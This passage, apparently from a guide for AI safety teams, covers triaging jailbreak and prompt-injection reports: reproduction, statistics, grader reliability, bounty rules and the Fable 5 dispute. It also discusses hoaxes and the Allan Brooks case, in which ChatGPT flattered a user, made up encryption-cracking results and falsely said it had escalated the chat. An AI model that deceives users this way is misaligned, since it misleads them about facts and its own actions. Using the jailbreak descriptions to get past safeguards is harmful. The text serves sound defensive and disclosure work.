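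The observable effect is the field that reporters are most likely to get wrong. The chatbot replies about the key in Report A are observable, but a chatbot will often say such things to any user who keeps insisting on them. Like Adler's explanations, the replies would probably have appeared whether or not the theory was true. An answer to a question that the model otherwise refuses is better evidence.

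The last field matters because people can explain away almost any result once they have seen it. If Report B's writer agrees in advance to withdraw her claim if the model refuses all 20 questions, she can't easily decide afterwards that she expected 20 refusals. The team should also say beforehand what result would convince it.

Now take a sentence from Report A: "The Sovereign Key gives whoever types it lasting control of every model." The triager has to decide what "control", "lasting" and "every model" would look like in practice. One possible rewrite is:

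> An attacker with an ordinary account can make [any model the team chooses] answer at least 18 of 20 harmless questions it has been told to refuse. The attacker types [the key], closes the conversation, and asks the questions the next day in a new conversation without the key. The claim is wrong if the model refuses three or more.

The delay tests whether the control lasts, since a phrase that worked only within one conversation would fail. The writer has to fill in the key, but the team can fill in whichever model is easiest to test, because the claim covers every model and a failure on any of them refutes it. A very broad claim is unlikely to be true, but it can be quick to check. Here *c* might be under an hour, spread over two days.

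The triager should send the new sentence to the writer for approval before running the test. Otherwise the writer can fairly say that the team tested something he never claimed. He may reply with a narrower claim, which the team can then assess.

### Replies that protect a claim from testing

When a claim fails a test, or a team asks for a test, some reporters explain why the test can't settle the matter. In *Falsifiability*, Popper lists ways to save any theory from any result, such as adding an assumption, changing a definition or doubting the person who ran the experiment. His rule was to accept a new assumption only if it makes the theory easier to test. For instance, when Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling it. This gave them something new to look for, and they found Neptune.

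The same rule works for reporters' replies, many of which may be true. The triager can ask for whatever the reply implies should exist.

"It has been patched" is plausible, because companies update their models and filters often. Popper describes a similar case, in which someone claims to have seen a family of white ravens at the New York zoo, but the birds die before anyone can check. An investigator can still question witnesses and examine documents. A safety team can ask the reporter for the date, model version and account, then look for the conversation in its logs or run the steps on a stored copy of the old version. If the reporter is right, the attack should work on the old version and fail on the new one, which is a more precise prediction than the original claim. *V* is lower if the flaw is gone, though someone may have used it before the fix.

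A reporter may also say that the effect appears only in long conversations. This can be true, since each of a model's replies depends on the earlier messages. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* warns readers that even a new chatbot may start to mislead them in a long discussion, once it picks up what they want to hear. The team should ask for the complete conversation, along with any saved memory or custom instructions, and send the same messages to the same model version. Selected screenshots are not enough, because they may leave out the message in which the reporter told the model to play along.

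Reporters sometimes say that an attack is too dangerous to show. They are right not to publish a working universal jailbreak for biological weapons, but the company that runs the model needs the details to fix the flaw. The team can offer a private channel and a harmless test. For example, it could give a test model a made-up password, tell the model to keep it secret, and invite the reporter to extract it. A reporter who comes back with the right password has shown that the attack can make a model reveal something it was told to protect, without anyone producing dangerous text. This wouldn't prove that the same technique gets past the safeguards on biology, which may work differently, but it would justify a closer look.

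If the reporter says the tester did it wrong, the steps may have been incomplete. The team can ask for corrected steps in writing and have someone follow them exactly. If the reporter can't write down what he does differently, he can demonstrate it live on a model and questions the team chooses.

Sometimes the claim's meaning changes instead. After a failed test, Report A's writer might say that by "control" he meant a subtle influence on the model's tone. Popper allowed people to change their definitions but treated the result as a new theory that they had to test again. A triager can likewise log the new version as a separate report, with its own *p* and a *V* that is probably close to zero.

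None of these replies shows that a reporter is dishonest, and an honest reporter can meet the requests with little effort. If a reporter doesn't answer a request, the team can close the report and say what evidence would reopen it.

Safety teams can protect their own beliefs in the same ways. If an attack works, staff may call it a fluke, decide that the answer wasn't harmful, or suspect the reporter of faking the log. Popper advised people who criticise a rival theory to apply the same criticism to their own. A team that thinks a success was a fluke should be able to say how many more successes would change its mind.

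### Reports with no hypothesis

Reporters can do some of this work before they contact anyone. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* sets out three steps for its readers:

1. Give a description of the work to a leading model that has never discussed it, with memory and personalisation turned off. Ask for a critical analysis without saying whose work it is, and decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer.
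2. State a specific, testable, quantitative hypothesis, and design an experiment that could show it to be false. Register the prediction publicly, then run the experiment.
3. If the idea survives, write the shortest and simplest version possible, link to the raw data, and politely ask other people for feedback.

The first step is only a quick screen, because a model's assessment of an attack is much weaker evidence than a trial of it. Only the second step produces something a safety team could use.

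According to the post, an idea needs the second step to "qualify as science". Charlie Steiner, in the leading comment, calls this the weakest part of the essay. He argues that people can do science without a hypothesis, for example by collecting observations or building equipment, and without an experiment, by explaining existing results. He also worries that readers will take the requirements as a way to shut them out. But he agrees that the steps are a great way to convince other scientists without giving them much work. As a more general test, he suggests asking whether someone has worked hard to make the idea useful to others.

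Eggsyntax, who wrote the post, agrees with most of this but defends the simpler rule. Many of the ideas eggsyntax has read are fuzzy descriptions that make no definite claim about the world. If the post said that a hypothesis isn't always necessary, people fooled by a chatbot would assume they were the exceptions. Eggsyntax admits the balance is imperfect and asks for better ideas.

Most extraordinary vulnerability claims need a hypothesis, though Steiner is probably right about science in general. Someone who says an attacker can take control of a model is already predicting what will happen when the attacker tries. Asking for the steps and the expected result only makes that prediction explicit.

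His objection does apply to people who report something they saw without claiming to know how to cause it. Suppose a user opens a chatbot and finds a stranger's conversation in her history. She has no hypothesis, no steps and no success rate, and the conversation is gone when she reloads the page. A triager who insisted on the full sentence would close her report, although she may have noticed a serious leak of private data. She can still give the time, her account name and a screenshot, and the company can check its server records for that minute.

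## Reproducing the attack

After the reporter and the team agree on what the claim predicts, the first attempts to test it often fail for mundane reasons. The triager may paste the prompt into the public website when the reporter used the developer interface, or the company may have updated the model since the reporter's test. Such a failure is hardly evidence against the claim, so the team should collect a few details before running the test.

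### What to ask for, and in what order

The team needs the exact input first, because no test can start without it. This includes every character the reporter sent, any attached files and, for a prompt injection, the page or email that carried it. Report A's writer has not yet revealed his key, so there is no point in asking him about anything else.

The team next needs to know which version of the model the reporter used and how they accessed it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a single model may be available on a website, through a developer interface and inside other companies' products, often in several modes. To fix a flaw, they need the model, the version, the access channel and the user's location, since location can affect which laws apply. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the survey collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box, so a team will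 usually have to ask the reporter for these details.

Third, the team should ask for the settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and any memory, custom instructions or tools that were switched on. It should then ask for the full log, with times and the account name, to compare with its own records.

The reporter should say how many times they tried the attack, including failures. An attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 200 tries about 87% of the time. A reporter who sends only the log of a successful try may sincerely believe the attack is reliable.

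Teams can also ask whether the reporter has published the attack or is about to. People who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to decide what to handle first, but of the 12 systems, only those run by Google and CERT, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, include the question. The answer changes how long the report can wait, though not *p*.

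Anthropic pays security bounties only for reports with enough detail to reproduce the issue, and it asks people who email it about jailbreaks to include enough detail to replicate them. Requiring that detail is reasonable as a condition of payment, but a team should ask for it at least once before closing a serious report that lacks it.

### How many tries are enough

A model's answers vary, so an attack can work on one attempt and fail on the next. OpenAI therefore requires a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time to qualify for its safety bounty. If an attack works exactly half the time, the probability of five failures in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so five straight failures are good evidence that an attack falls below OpenAI's threshold.

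They are poor evidence that the attack never works. If its success rate is *r*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which that chance drops to 5%, and any higher rate would make the run of failures even less likely. Solving (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly

*r* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *r* is close to −*r* when *r* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It overstates the bound when *n* is small:

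| Failures in a row, no success | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The less a failed attempt hurts the attacker, the lower the bound needs to be. Someone who tries a jailbreak with a 5% success rate 60 times will get through at least once about 95% of the time, unless the company notices and closes the account. If 10,000 assistants read a web page with a planted instruction that works 5% of the time, it will hijack about 500 of them. OpenAI's bar therefore excludes attacks that could do real damage, though it does allow staff to check a claim quickly.

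Even that check is unreliable when an attack's true success rate is close to the threshold. If the team runs 20 tries and requires 10 successes, an attack with a true rate of 70% will pass 98% of the time and one with a true rate of 30% will pass 5% of the time. An attack that works exactly half the time should qualify, but it will fail the check about four times in ten. For borderline results, the team can run another 50 tries, which takes little extra work once someone has set up the first 20.

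These calculations assume that every try has the same chance of success, which is often untrue when the questions differ. Report B's 14 successes in 20 could mean that the paragraph works 70% of the time on any question, or that it always works on 14 of them and never on the other six. Rerunning the six failures would help show which is true. If every question had a 70% chance, all six would fail again only about once in 1,400 times. This matters because the six failures may be on the dangerous questions.

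### Three controls

A successful attack means little without a control. The simplest control is to ask the same questions the same number of times without the attack. Report B's writer says the model "normally refuses" her questions. If it refuses all 20 without her paragraph, getting 14 answers with the paragraph is strong evidence that the attack works. If it answers 12 without the paragraph, chance could easily explain the difference.

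The second control is a fresh account. After weeks of conversation, a chatbot's memory may record that the reporter is a toxicologist or likes to play games with it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required prompts to work "from a clean chat" for similar reasons. Someone other than the reporter should run the test, with memory and custom instructions turned off.

The third control is to check that the answer is accurate and harmful. A model can stop refusing and adopt a sinister tone but still produce nonsense. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a set of forbidden questions and an automated grader that scores both how willing a model is to answer and how capable the answer is. It found that earlier graders significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked compared with human judges, partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also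 tended to make the model less capable. In two experiments to isolate this effect, rewriting prompts in the style of known jailbreaks significantly reduced the model's ability to respond to them.

That result comes from older models, and the loss of capability may be smaller in current ones. It is still a good reason not to count an attack as successful just because the model stops refusing.

### How far to trust an automated grader

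Hundreds of tries produce more text than a team can read, so another AI model usually grades the answers. The choice of grader can change the result. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested on two Claude models. With a grader based on fixed rules, the attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Claude Haiku appeared to be the weaker model instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

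*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated graders with human verdicts on 596 answers. It measured precision, the share of a grader's reported successes that people agree with, and recall, the share of true successes the grader catches. A purpose-built classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it missed few successful attacks but counted some failures as successes. Three general chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.65 down to 0.06, which means the worst missed 94% of successful attacks. When the researchers tried to fool the chat models, they changed the verdict between 57% and 100% of the time.

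Graders can miss successful attacks or count failed ones as successes. The grader in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), checked against human labels on 600 answers, missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks, including 33% of those in biology and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity. Its false-positive rate was below 5% for every model. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tested attacks on AI agents, human reviewers checked samples of two graders' verdicts and agreed with 94% of one grader's and 98% of the other's. In every error they found, the grader had counted a failed attack as a success.

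The kind of task probably explains some of this. *Defense-as-Skill* counts an attack as successful only if the record of the agent's actions shows the intended effect, not if the agent merely reads the malicious text. Whether a file left the account is a factual question, but judging whether a page of biology would help someone make a weapon takes expertise, and a cautious grader may miss that it would.

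*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that graders that add structure to the judgement, such as StrongREJECT, agreed with people better than graders that gave a single overall verdict. StrongREJECT, released two years earlier, performed consistently well on both datasets tested.

A triage team can adjust its estimates for a grader's errors. If the grader catches only two thirds of true successes, as in biology above, the upper bound on the attack's success rate after *n* graded failures is about 4.5/*n*, not 3/*n*, and the team needs 50% more tries to reach the same confidence. False positives matter more when an attack never works, because a 4.6% false-positive rate will still produce about three apparent successes in 60 tries. A person should therefore read every apparent success and a sample of the failures.

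### Anthropic's test for a universal jailbreak

To show that a jailbreak is universal, a reporter has to use it on questions someone else chose. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, over two months, trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Nobody earned the reward of up to $15,000.

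The four winners of the February 2025 public challenge all got detailed answers to its eight questions, but Anthropic judged only one of their jailbreaks to be universal. It called another borderline because its finder had to feed the model parts of the last answer and substantially rework the prompt for some other questions. The remaining two did not meet the contest's definition of universal. A triager who looked only at the answers would have counted all four as universal.

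Claude graded each answer by deciding whether it shared enough detail with one written by an internal model without safeguards. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall, and 10% on one question. Anthropic later estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. It also regraded the work of two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth.

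In its current bounty programme, Anthropic gives participants free access to a copy of the protected model and a fixed set of biological questions. It scores the answers for detail and accuracy using an internal rubric, and the payment depends on the score. OpenAI's 2025 programme was similar. It paid $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 for a set of prompts that together did so.

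A list like this is stricter than it looks if each question gets only one try. An attack that works 70% of the time on every question will succeed on ten in a row only about 3% of the time. With five tries per question, it will succeed on all ten about 98% of the time, so a company should state how many retries it allows. It could also hold back a few questions until the reporter has submitted the prompt, so that nobody can tailor the prompt to the full list.

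The company that receives a report also grades it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that researchers can't see the rubrics and that developers have a reason to grade findings low, since they like to boast that their models withstood outside testing. They want each developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and ideally to let an independent expert hear appeals. Both have been frustrated when reporting jailbreaks to developers, so they are not neutral. But a reporter who disagrees with a grade can't check it, and neither can anyone else.

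### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, people who had seen very similar outputs disagreed about whether they showed a jailbreak. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which only a small group of trusted partners could use. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that run separately from the model.

Soon afterwards, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on subjects such as cybersecurity and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The company said he had got past the model's conversational refusals, which doesn't disable the classifiers.

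Anthropic counted no universal jailbreaks on Fable 5, but others applied a looser standard. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks had been bypassed. Mozilla's AI bug bounty platform, 0DIN (2026), counted 11 working jailbreaks on Fable 5, down from 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not verify nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. The evidence points more strongly to a finding by Amazon researchers as the cause of the order than to Pliny's viral post, which 0DIN blames. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the directive came after officials learned that the Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports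 that a person close to the White House also named Amazon. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions a second researcher's report, so Pliny's claim may have added to the alarm.

Nobody seriously disputes that the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Officials reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

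Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal" jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. In fuller tests later, several weaker models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

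Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the research paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work and that this was not a bypass. But she also writes that the model had refused the researchers' first request.

The two sides were answering different questions. The safeguards had failed to block something they were set to block, which meets the usual definition of a jailbreak. Anthropic's evidence suggested that the attacker had gained nothing unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic largely accepts both points. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and calls a breach of that margin a minor jailbreak. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags more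 harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

A useful fourth control is to give the same task to other available models. A credible source justifies raising *p*, but *V* depends on what the attack adds to what attackers already have. Anthropic has since built this comparison into a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The scale adds up scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of turning the jailbreak into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is informational. One example is a jailbreak that leads a model to Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but the same output scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

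A result of zero applies only to the outputs that somebody has tested. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. This test can show that the safeguards let a request through, but it is a poor way to learn whether the technique would also let the model find flaws that no other model can. Testing variants of the jailbreak would answer that question, and CNAS recommends that the government set up a standing process to reproduce reported jailbreaks and their variants and try them on models from across the industry.

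### Claims that come with a cheap test

Jailbreaks are awkward to verify because they need many tries and a judgement about each answer. Some claims that sound far more extraordinary can be checked in minutes. RSA encryption, for instance, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that someone multiplied to make a very large one. If a person claims to be able to break RSA, the team can multiply two large secret primes, send the person the result and ask for the primes. A computer can check the answer almost instantly by multiplying the two numbers, and nobody has to read about the method.

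In March 2021 Claus-Peter Schnorr, a German mathematician with a signature scheme named after him, posted a paper announcing a factoring method that he said destroyed RSA. His reputation was a reason to take the claim seriously, but the paper didn't include the factors of any number large enough to prove it. Léo Ducas, a cryptographer in Amsterdam, wrote a short program that ran the method's central step at sizes the paper discussed, and published the code. The method needs that step to produce many useful relations between numbers, and it didn't produce them at anywhere near the necessary rate. Other people could run the program themselves, so they didn't have to rely on either man's word.

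For generations, people had offered failed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need about 200 days to read its 17 million lines. But the proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

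The form of the evidence made the announcement's base rate almost irrelevant, because *c* was so low that even a tiny *p* justified a check. Anyone who had judged the announcement by its base rate would have dismissed it. With any Lean proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture and that the proof does not rely on an unproved assumption, but this is much less work than reading 17 million lines.

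Prompt injection claims are easier to test objectively than jailbreak claims. If a reporter says that a planted email makes an assistant leak files, the team can put a dummy document in a test account and check whether the assistant leaks it, so nobody has to grade the result. When a claim has no such test, it is worth spending a few minutes trying to invent one before booking three days of an expert's time.

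### When nobody should write the evidence down

A full log of a successful jailbreak for biological weapons would itself be dangerous, so asking a stranger to email one is a bad idea. The reporter can instead send the method through a private channel, with the answers redacted to show only their structure. The company then runs the method on its own questions, inside a restricted system, and keeps the results there. The method can first be tested on a harmless stand-in, like the made-up password suggested earlier, so that few reports require testing with dangerous questions.

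Nobody should test such answers by following them. Anthropic's method of comparing an answer with one from an unprotected model avoids this, although it treats the unprotected model as correct. Since automated graders miss so much in biology, a specialist with permission to see the material should read the answers that score near the grading threshold.

Redacted evidence is useful only if the recipient follows up. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed what is now SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and attached redacted screenshots of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Redaction weakens the evidence, but the recipient should still respond by asking for the method.

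Confidentiality terms also restrict what researchers can share. Anthropic's biological programme forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, even fixed ones, without the company's express consent. OpenAI's 2025 programme put all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. Keeping a working weapon recipe secret is sensible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the terms don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. They want an exception for such warnings.

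Possessing sexual images of children is a crime, so if a model produces them, a reporter who saves them as proof may be breaking the law, and so may the triager who opens the attachment. Few of the systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed offer any guidance on this. Their proposed form starts with a question about such images. If the reporter answers yes, the form blocks the ordinary submission and directs them to the appropriate authorities. A company's form should do the same before the reporter can upload anything.

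### Letting machines run the check

Much of the work of reproducing an attack is repetitive, and AI agents can now do a good deal of it. Ullah and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, built a group of agents that takes a public record of a software flaw, rebuilds the vulnerable program and tries to produce a working exploit. It reproduced 428 of 841 flaws, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 each. At that price, one attempt on each of the roughly 10,000 reports Microsoft receives in a month would cost about $28,000, compared with $1.5 million for an hour of an engineer's time on each at $150 an hour.

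Models have improved since then, so the success rate is probably higher now. But every flaw in that experiment was already known to be real, and an outside researcher's report is often vaguer than a public record. The experiment also didn't measure how often such a system would "reproduce" a flaw that doesn't exist.

Suppose that the agents report success on 1% of false reports and 51% of true ones. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 51 and raises a 15% base rate to 90%. A failure has a ratio of about one half and lowers it only to 8%. The agents' attempts are therefore useful for finding reports that deserve immediate attention, but not for deciding which ones to close. With *V* at $500,000, a report that the agents failed to reproduce would still justify several days of a person's time, if the team had them.

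For jailbreaks, sending a prompt 300 times is trivial to automate, but grading the answers is difficult. A report of a prompt injection also contains text designed to take over an AI system, so it could take over the AI agent that reads it. The agent should therefore run in an isolated environment with dummy data, no access to other reports and no permission to close tickets.

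## Hoaxes, delusions and exaggerated findings

A failed reproduction can show that a claim is false, but not how it came about. The claim may be a deliberate hoax, a sincere error, or an exaggeration, intentional or not, of a real finding.

The origin of a false claim affects which check will expose it. Hoaxers choose evidence that will satisfy the reader, so the team needs a check the hoaxer couldn't prepare for. People who are sincerely wrong often rely on a misleading source, such as a chatbot, and may send more from the same source if the team asks for more evidence. Comparing the headline with the underlying data is often enough to expose an exaggeration.

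The reply should also depend on whether the team suspects a hoax, a sincere mistake or an exaggeration. A hoaxer may publish whatever the team writes, so the safest reply is a short statement of what the team tested and found. A sincere reporter also needs enough detail to repeat the test. Someone who has exaggerated needs to know which part of the claim the team accepts, because that part may still describe a flaw. When a triager can't tell a hoaxer from a sincere reporter, it is better to assume sincerity, since explaining a test to a hoaxer wastes only a few minutes.

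### Sokal's article

In late 1994 Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, sent an article called "Transgressing the Boundaries" to *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies. The article drew political and philosophical morals from modern physics, and Sokal had deliberately filled it with nonsense. The journal published it in its spring/summer 1996 issue. That May, Sokal revealed the hoax in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*. *Sokal's Hoax* (1996), an essay by the physicist Steven Weinberg, quotes Sokal's explanation that the editors accepted the article because "it sounded good" and flattered their ideological preconceptions.

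The editors of *Social Text* received a sympathetic article from Alan Sokal, a real professor of physics. They said they had asked him to cut much of the jargon, so the jargon did not win them over. They published the article because they took him for a progressive scientist who was willing to criticise science in public. According to Discover's *I Refute It Thus*, they argued that because theirs was not a scientific journal, they could reasonably assume that an established physicist had his physics right. Sokal replied that they should at least have sent the article to another physicist. SMU's *Alan Sokal's Postmodern Hoax* describes the errors as howlers that any physics student would have caught immediately.

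The editors' assumption was a sound guard against accidental errors. A physics professor is much less likely than a stranger to get physics wrong by mistake, but he is better able to make a deliberate error look right. A safety team that raises *p* because a reporter has good credentials should remember that they are evidence of competence and only weak evidence of intent.

The two sides also disagreed about what happened before publication. According to Electronic Book Review's *sokal text*, the co-editor Andrew Ross said Sokal had resisted general revisions, while Sokal said he had repeatedly asked for substantive comments and received none. A safety team can avoid such disputes by making its requests in writing.

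### Papers written by a program

In 2005 three MIT graduate students, Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, wrote SCIgen, a program that produces fake computer science papers. It fills sentence templates with random technical terms and adds graphs and references. The results are laid out like real papers, but the sentences have little to do with each other. The students submitted two of these papers to a large conference that they suspected had low standards, and the conference accepted one, titled "Rooter".

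The organisers later explained that no reviewer had responded by the deadline, so they had accepted "Rooter" as a non-reviewed paper. They withdrew the acceptance after the students announced what they had done. The organisers had treated a lack of objections as approval, and a safety team would make the same mistake if it automatically escalated any report that nobody had reviewed within a week.

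Other people then used SCIgen to pad their publication records, without intending to admit it. Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, wrote software to recognise the program's vocabulary and told the publishers Springer and IEEE what he had found. Together they withdrew more than 120 papers in 2014.

### The grievance studies papers

Starting in August 2017, James Lindsay, Peter Boghossian and Helen Pluckrose spent about a year writing 20 fake papers for journals in gender studies and related fields, which they called "grievance studies". By the time they went public in October 2018, journals had accepted seven and published four of those. The hoaxers had given up on six, and seven were still under consideration.

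One accepted paper reworked part of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* as an argument about feminism. Another reported a study of dogs and their owners in the parks of Portland, Oregon, whose author claimed to have inspected the genitals of nearly 10,000 dogs. Its reviewers saw a conventional study with a literature review, data and an author named Helen Wilson from a research institute in Portland.

Readers exposed the hoax in the summer of 2018, when people mocked the dog paper on social media and journalists tried to find its listed author, Wilson. The journal asked for proof of her identity, which the hoaxers couldn't provide because neither she nor her institute existed. They then revealed the project earlier than they had planned. A search for the institute would have exposed this paper before publication, but not all of the others, because some carried the name of a real retired professor who had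 agreed to lend it.

### The missing control group

Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, objected that the grievance studies project had no control group and so supported no scientific conclusion. If journals in economics or medicine had accepted equally bad papers just as often, the result would count against peer review in general. Sullivan had made a similar point in 1996, writing that Sokal's experiment did not settle whether Sokal had merely tricked some editors or whether their whole field was unsound.

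Lindsay, Boghossian and Pluckrose described their work as a kind of ethnography, not a comparison between fields. They learned how the field worked by writing for it and revising their drafts in response to reviewers' comments. They reported that their early, cruder hoaxes had failed, which suggests that the journals did not accept just anything.

This fairly defends the narrow conclusion that certain journals accepted certain bad papers. But the hoaxers also concluded that something had gone wrong in particular fields, and they needed a comparison to show that. When the sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz later analysed the project as if it had been an experiment, he found that journals were more likely to accept the papers that claimed to rest on empirical data. Reviewers in most fields take an author's data on trust, so those acceptances may reveal little about gender studies in particular.

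Fake reports alone can't show how well a safety team screens claims. Suppose a journalist sends a company 20 fake reports, and 7 get past the first screen to an engineer. A team could stop all 20 by closing every report it receives, so the journalist would also have to send true reports to judge the screen. If 18 out of 20 true reports got through, the likelihood ratio for passing would be 90% to 35%, or about 2.6, and the screen would be useful. If only 7 got through, the screen would be worthless because true and fake reports would pass at the same rate. A company can run this test on itself by mixing known flaws and known fakes into the queue.

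### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. During a conversation that lasted some 300 hours over 21 days, he came to believe that he had discovered mathematics that could take down the internet. Brooks wrote 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the *New York Times* analysed the conversation for *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, republished by DT Next.

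The error grew in small steps. Brooks said that current ways of modelling the world seemed too flat, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". They then developed a theory in which numbers "emerge" over time. Brooks, who had not finished high school, was sceptical and wanted proof. ChatGPT wrote real programs to attack encryption and, when these made little progress, made up results. It told him that one simulation had cracked the encryption that protects global payments, and that he had to warn people.

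Brooks emailed computer security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, and phoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. ChatGPT drafted his messages and suggested that he add "independent security researcher" to his LinkedIn profile, so anyone who judged the warnings by their polish or the sender's title was judging ChatGPT's work. Only a mathematician at a US federal agency replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT explained the lack of other replies as a sign of how serious the findings were.

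Brooks doubted his discovery enough to ask ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. But if a chatbot gives the same reassurance whether or not the mathematics is sound, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence either way, and asking 50 times does not change that. All the answers also came from a conversation that already treated the discovery as real.

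Brooks finally stopped believing in the discovery after he described the work to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which he used in his job. Gemini put the chance that the claims were true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT with this, and after a long exchange it replied that the discovery wasn't real.

Gemini answered Brooks differently because he had put the whole story in his first message instead of building it up piece by piece. The model was not more sceptical in general. When Hill and Freedman gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4, which were current at the time, excerpts from the middle of Brooks's conversation and asked each to continue, both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. This supports the advice, from the checklist for people who think they have made a breakthrough with a chatbot, to use a model that has never discussed the work. It is also a reason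 not to paste a reporter's full transcript into an AI model and ask whether the discovery is real.

Human readers can have the same problem. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analysed the full transcript of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. Wilkins writes in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Adler began to doubt his own expertise as he read it. Adler found that ChatGPT had told Brooks it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review, although it had no way to do so. Someone who reports a problem and says the company already knows about it may sincerely believe this because a chatbot said so.

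The official's request for proof was reasonable, but it left Brooks to decide what counted as proof, and he already had simulations he believed in. It would have been better to give him the factoring challenge suggested earlier for claims to have broken RSA. ChatGPT might have made up two primes for Brooks, but he could have multiplied them himself and seen that they gave the wrong number, without having to trust ChatGPT or the official.

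Such a reply is also kinder than silence, though a reporter in distress needs more than a mathematical challenge. The triager shouldn't attempt a diagnosis. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but the therapist he saw afterwards did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

### The 80% ransomware figure

Exaggerated claims often come from people with good credentials. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) stated that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. Two of the paper's four authors worked at MIT's business school and two at Safe Security, a company that sells cybersecurity products.

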